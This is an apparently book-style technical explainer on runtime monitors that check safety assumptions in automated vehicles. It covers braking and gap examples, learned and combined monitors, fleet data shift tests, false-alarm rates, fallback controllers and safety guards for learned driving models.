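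The simplest monitor checks the requirement itself. Engineers use such monitors in testing to check each run for a collision, but on the road the report comes too late. Suppose one car follows another at a distance of 34 metres, both travelling at 30 metres per second. This gap is enough if the follower can brake at 6 m/s² and the lead car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². But a film of water under the follower's tyres limits its braking to 4 m/s². If the lead car brakes at 8 m/s², the follower hits it 3.7 seconds later, while still travelling at 17 m/s. A monitor for "never hit the car ahead" reports a violation only when the cars collide.

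A monitor that compares the gap with the minimum following distance does no better, because the software calculates that distance from the false assumption about braking. A monitor that checks the assumption itself, that the follower can brake at 6 m/s², could raise an alarm before the lead car brakes. The follower could then drop back to 71 metres, which is enough with the weaker braking.

Aniculăesei (2024), in *Engineering of Safety in Automated Safety-Critical Systems*, argues that monitors of requirements miss failed assumptions because engineers often don't write the assumptions down. For example, a robot's collision avoidance may rely on a maximum speed for moving obstacles that nobody has stated as a condition. The thesis describes several runs of a transport robot that was later tried out on a hospital ward. In one run, the assumption has failed but the robot still meets its safety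 requirement, so a monitor of the requirement would not detect the failure. In another, the assumption has failed and the robot also violates the requirement. Aniculăesei proposes that engineers attach assumptions to each safety requirement during design, turn them into logical formulas that the system can evaluate, and test these monitors along with the system.

Predictive monitors are a compromise that involves raising an alarm before a violation occurs. Cluitmans (2025) studies them in *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees*. In *Predictive Monitoring of Black-Box Dynamical Systems*, Henzinger, Kresse and colleagues (2025) predict a system's future states from its past ones without knowing how its controller works. For the two cars, this could give some warning once the gap begins to shrink. But while both cars cruise at the same speed, their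 motion doesn't show that the road is slippery.

### What a car can observe

| Assumption | What the car can measure | What it can't find out this way |
|---|---|---|
| The road allows braking at 6 m/s² | Wheel slip, temperature | Whether there is ice further ahead |
| Visibility is at least 150 metres | How far away it detects lane markings and other cars | Whether fog begins around the next bend |
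| The lead car brakes at no more than 8 m/s² | The lead car's speed, by radar | Whether it is about to brake harder |
| The distance estimate is within 1 metre of the true gap | Differences between camera and radar | Whether both are wrong in the same way |
| The scene resembles the test data | How unusual the sensor data are | Whether the difference matters for safety |
| Drivers may overtake the car ahead | Nothing, unless engineers have provided for police cars and similar cases | Whether a police officer is holding back the traffic |

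Even a direct measurement may come too late. When radar shows the lead car braking at 10 m/s², the follower can do little except brake, which it should already be doing. But poor grip often lasts for minutes, so a vehicle that detects it has time to react.

Some assumptions about sensors are easy to check. One, from the survey by Li and colleagues, limits how many measurements may go missing in any stretch of a given length, which a car can check by counting. It is much harder to check whether perception interprets the measurements correctly, because the car has no true answer to compare with. The car can measure how unusual an image is, but Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) point out in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* that it is unclear how far an unusual picture of a stop sign weakens a guarantee against collisions.

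A vehicle has no dedicated monitor for an assumption that nobody wrote down. A general monitor for unusual scenes might react to a police car zigzagging across the lanes, but it wouldn't indicate that overtaking is forbidden.

### Learning a monitor from simulations

*From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* (2023) notes that all software has an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which it works, but that engineers may find the ODD hard to determine in advance for a system with learned parts, such as a neural network. They can instead learn a monitor for the ODD from simulations, treating the network as a black box.

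Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, describe how simulated scenes become training data for such monitors. Their example is TaxiNet, a neural network that helps an aircraft follow the centreline of a runway using a camera. The group's 2022 method applies the idea to ODDs and improves the monitor by searching for its mistakes. For the following car, it would work roughly like this:

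1. Engineers choose what the monitor may observe, such as rainfall, time of day and speed. It can't use the true gap, because the car doesn't have it.
2. They simulate many scenes and record the observations in each, along with whether the car soon afterwards broke its requirement.
3. A learning algorithm looks for a rule that predicts the violations, such as "raise an alarm if it rains more than 5 mm per hour after dusk".
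4. The engineers test the rule on new scenes. Whenever its prediction is wrong, they add the scene to the training data and learn a new rule.

The last step, conformance testing, can provide a statistical guarantee. If a finished monitor makes no mistakes in 299 new scenes, engineers can be 95% confident that it is wrong in fewer than 1% of scenes from the same simulator.

The choice of observations limits what any monitor can detect. Suppose the camera fails when the sun is low and straight ahead, but the monitor observes only the weather and the time. A car driving west in the evening produces the same observations as one driving east, so the monitor has to raise an alarm for both or for neither, however many scenes the engineers simulate.

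The group has since combined several learned monitors into ensembles. If three monitors are each wrong 5% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is wrong 0.7% of the time. Monitors trained in the same simulator may share mistakes, though, and voting doesn't correct those. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) addresses a different weakness, the uncertainty in a learned model's probabilities. Its method learns a model in which the system moves between states that the monitor can't observe directly, and gives each probability as a range instead of a single number. Conformance testing then refines the model.

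### Combining the confidence of several monitors

A proof usually depends on several assumptions, and a monitor can rarely determine with certainty whether any of them holds. Ruchkin and colleagues first prove the system safe under explicit assumptions and write a logical formula for which combinations of them are sufficient. They then build a monitor for each assumption that outputs the probability that the assumption holds, and calibrate it on recorded data so that when it outputs 80%, the assumption holds about 80% of the time. Finally, they combine these probabilities into a single confidence that the guarantee still applies.

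Suppose one monitor reports 95% confidence in the assumption about road grip and another reports 90% confidence in the distance estimate. If the proof needs both assumptions, the confidence that both hold is the product, 85.5%. If the proof needs only one of two sensors to work, and the monitors report 90% and 80% confidence in them, the result is $1 - 0.1 \times 0.2$, or 98%. Both calculations assume that failures are independent. If the grip assumption and the distance estimate tend to fail together, multiplying underestimates the confidence that both hold, which can be as high as 90%.

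Ruchkin and colleagues tested five ways of combining monitors on two simulated systems, each with two assumptions. The first is a version of the Mountain Car task, in which a car must reach the top of a hill within 110 steps, but the hill is sometimes steeper than the proof assumes. The second is an underwater vehicle that must stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline, but one of its fins jams in about a third of the runs. The table shows how well most of the methods predicted safety. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that the method gave every safe moment a higher confidence than every unsafe one.

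| Method | Mountain Car | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor of the starting conditions or current state | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Monitor of the equations of motion | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Weighted average of both | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Product of both | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Bayesian estimate | 0.76 | 0.92 |

Every combination did better than either monitor alone. The last two methods need recordings of both monitors running together, but teams that use the product can develop the monitors separately.

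For Mountain Car, the product sometimes overstated the chance of safety, by up to 18 percentage points, and tuning the monitors to be more cautious hardly changed this. One monitor became more cautious on average but less so when its confidence was above 90%, which is when a car would be most likely to rely on it. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore suggest using such monitors as an early warning, not for the final decision about safety.

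Their good scores also depend on how the researchers chose the assumptions. When an assumption failed, Mountain Car succeeded only 18% of the time, and the underwater vehicle stayed safe only 6% of the time. On a highway, by contrast, most trips on a slippery road end without a collision because the lead car never brakes hard. A grip monitor would therefore predict collisions poorly, even if it were always right about the grip.

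### Comparing road data with test data

The assumption that traffic resembles the test data concerns many trips, so engineers can check it with data from a whole fleet. Lu, Wang and colleagues did this in *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (August 2026), using recordings from the Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi. Their main dataset contains about 177,000 segments, each 10 to 15 seconds long, in which another vehicle cuts in.

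A neural network first summarises each segment as 64 numbers. The researchers then train a second program, a classifier, to tell which of two datasets a segment came from, and test it on segments it hasn't seen, half from each. If the datasets have the same distribution, it can only guess, so its accuracy will be about 50%. If $a$ is the accuracy of the best possible classifier, the total variation distance between the two distributions of summaries is

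$$2\left(a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Any real classifier may be worse than the best possible one, so its accuracy gives only a lower estimate of the distance.

With the driving software unchanged, the classifier distinguished different weeks in the same region with 53.3% accuracy and different regions in the same week with 66.5% accuracy, corresponding to distances of 6.7% and 33%. Unless perception errors shift less than the traffic does, even the smaller shift would be too large for a robust error bound from the previous section with a 5% failure probability.

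For moderate shifts, Lu and colleagues look for groups of similar segments that are much more common in one dataset than in the other. Between weeks, they found more U-turns on the test routes, more large vehicles cutting in, and temporary road changes that slowed the cars. They then reweight the old data to match the new mix of segments, as in importance sampling. They used this method to estimate how often driving became uncomfortable in two later weeks, and both estimates were within 1% of the measured frequency.

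Reweighting assumes that similar segments lead to discomfort equally often in both periods. The search for groups is also sensitive to how many numbers describe each segment. With 128 numbers instead of 64, the classifier still detected a shift, but the search found no groups responsible for it. The inputs are positions, speeds and road features, not camera images, so the test would not detect a week of fog unless the fog changed how people drove.

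A single car also cannot use the test to decide whether to slow down. Even with 4,000 test segments, which amount to at least 11 hours of recorded cut-ins, the measured accuracy is uncertain by about 1.5 percentage points either way.

### Why most alarms can be false

A monitor that is right almost all the time can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose an assumption fails on 0.1% of trips, and a monitor catches 99% of these failures but also raises an alarm on 1% of normal trips. In a million trips, the assumption fails on 1,000, and the monitor catches 990 of them. It also raises an alarm on 9,990 of the 999,000 normal trips. The share of alarms that are right is

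$$\frac{990}{990 + 9{,}990} \approx 9\%$$

The result depends mainly on the false-alarm rate:

| Normal trips with an alarm | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 91% |

These rates are per trip, and a monitor may check its assumption thousands of times on each trip. At ten checks per second, a 20-minute trip has 12,000 checks. If false alarms are independent, keeping the rate at 1% per trip requires the probability of a false alarm on each check to be less than one in a million. In practice, errors tend to cluster, which makes the requirement less strict.

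Accuracy is therefore a misleading measure of a monitor. One that never raises an alarm is wrong on 0.1% of trips, while the monitor in the example is wrong on 1%. Engineers need to measure missed failures and false alarms separately. They could also require two different monitors to raise an alarm before the car reacts. If each has the error rates in the example and their errors are independent, 91% of the joint alarms are correct, but the pair misses about 20 failures in a million trips instead of 10.

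How many false alarms are acceptable depends on how the car responds to an alarm. Ten false alarms for every correct one may be tolerable if the car only increases its following distance, but probably not if it stops on a highway.

### Slowing down or switching to a simpler controller

The mildest response is for the vehicle to lower its performance target, for example by slowing down. *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution* defines an ODD by both the surroundings and what the system delivers in them, so a car that can't drive safely at one speed may still be within its ODD at a lower one. In traffic moving at 19 m/s (68 km/h), a gap of 34 metres is enough even if the following car can brake at only 4 m/s².

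If the problem lies in a learned controller, a Simplex architecture lets a simpler controller that engineers have proved correct take over. The switch must happen while the simpler controller's assumptions still hold. In the three-part car, for example, the simple controller is safe only if the gap is more than 91 metres when it takes over. If the learned controller has been following at 36 metres, the proof doesn't cover the handover. Both controllers may also depend on the same brakes and distance estimate, and switching doesn't help if one of these has failed.

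### A guard that corrects the planner

A guard leaves the learned planner in charge and changes only its unsafe commands. Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, tested one in August 2026 on TFv6, a learned driving model that they did not retrain. The model outputs a steering command and a number between −1 (full braking) and 1 (full throttle). Five rules set limits on these commands, covering obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians, and steering at speed. If $x_0$ is the model's command and $C$ the set of commands that all the rules permit, the guard sends

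$$x^* = \underset{x \in C}{\operatorname{argmin}}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - x_0 \rVert^2$$

which is the permitted command closest to the original. If the model asks for 0.4 and the strictest rule allows at most −0.3, the car brakes at −0.3 and the steering stays the same.

The researchers used Fail2Drive, the benchmark of familiar and changed routes from the previous section:

| | Without the guard | With the guard |
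|---|---|---|
| Success on familiar routes | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| Success on changed routes | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Routes with a pedestrian collision | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Routes with a collision with a fixed object | 15.0% | 7.7% |
| Routes with a vehicle collision | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Routes on which the car was too slow | 72.3% | 92.0% |

The guard prevented some of the crashes into walls painted to look like a road, because it brakes for any solid object that the radar detects on the planned path. But it also caused delays, and the share of routes that ran out of time rose by 5 to 8 percentage points. On Bench2Drive, a benchmark of scenarios familiar to the model, success fell from 99.0% to 94.8%. The comparison on Fail2Drive isn't perfectly controlled, because the scores without the guard come from a public leaderboard and those with it come from the researchers' own runs.

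The guard also relies on assumptions. It uses the model's own detections as well as radar, so it can't correct for an obstacle that both miss. Its obstacle rule, based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, assumes certain braking rates and would brake too late on a slippery road, so the guard doesn't replace a grip monitor. It also can't plan a new path. In one case, the model steered the car into the oncoming lane, and the guard could only stop the car because no permitted command would let it continue.

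### Stopping has its own assumptions

Stopping as a last resort is safe only if the surroundings allow it. Suppose the follower stops in its lane on a highway. A driver approaching at 30 m/s who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 120 metres to stop. If fog or a bend limits the view to 80 metres, that driver may hit the stopped car. Stopping on the shoulder avoids this but requires a free shoulder and a safe way to reach it. A car that stops on a level crossing or in rising floodwater may be in more danger than one that keeps moving.

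Pulling over can also be dangerous. In October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The car stopped, then dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet while trying to pull over, a manoeuvre that was safe only if nobody was under the car.

Engineers therefore need an environment model for each fallback, with assumptions about the traffic behind, the shoulder and the space around the car. The car also has to check these assumptions before it needs the fallback. Before a long tunnel without a shoulder, for instance, it may have to slow down while it still has somewhere to stop.

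### Revising the model with fleet data

Alarms and recordings from the fleet can show engineers where the environment model is wrong. The fix depends on which assumption was wrong. If a lead car brakes at 9 m/s², the assumed braking limit of 8 m/s² is false. Raising the limit to 9 m/s² increases the gap needed at 30 m/s from 34 to 40 metres, and engineers have to repeat every proof that used the old limit. If large vehicles cut in more often than the model predicts, engineers can change the probability in their Scenic program and recalculate the failure rate.

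A missing variable is harder to find, because the recordings may not contain it either. Lu and colleagues sorted their segments into 27 groups and compared events that software had detected in one month with problems that people had reported and reviewed over a year. The events and problems were concentrated in largely the same groups, with a rank correlation of 0.84. Automatic detection can therefore help engineers decide where to look, but someone still has to watch the recordings and recognise what the model lacks. One group contains segments that fit no clear pattern, and it may be a good place to search for situations like a rolling road block.

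Fleet data also depend on when and where the cars were allowed to drive. If a monitor keeps them off the road in heavy rain, the recordings will contain little heavy rain, and the model of it won't improve. Engineers can collect the missing data on a test track or with human drivers. Once they have used a recording to revise the model, they can't use it as independent evidence for the new version. If one car braking at 9 m/s² led them to raise the model's braking limit to exactly 9, they need new recordings to find out how often other cars brake harder.
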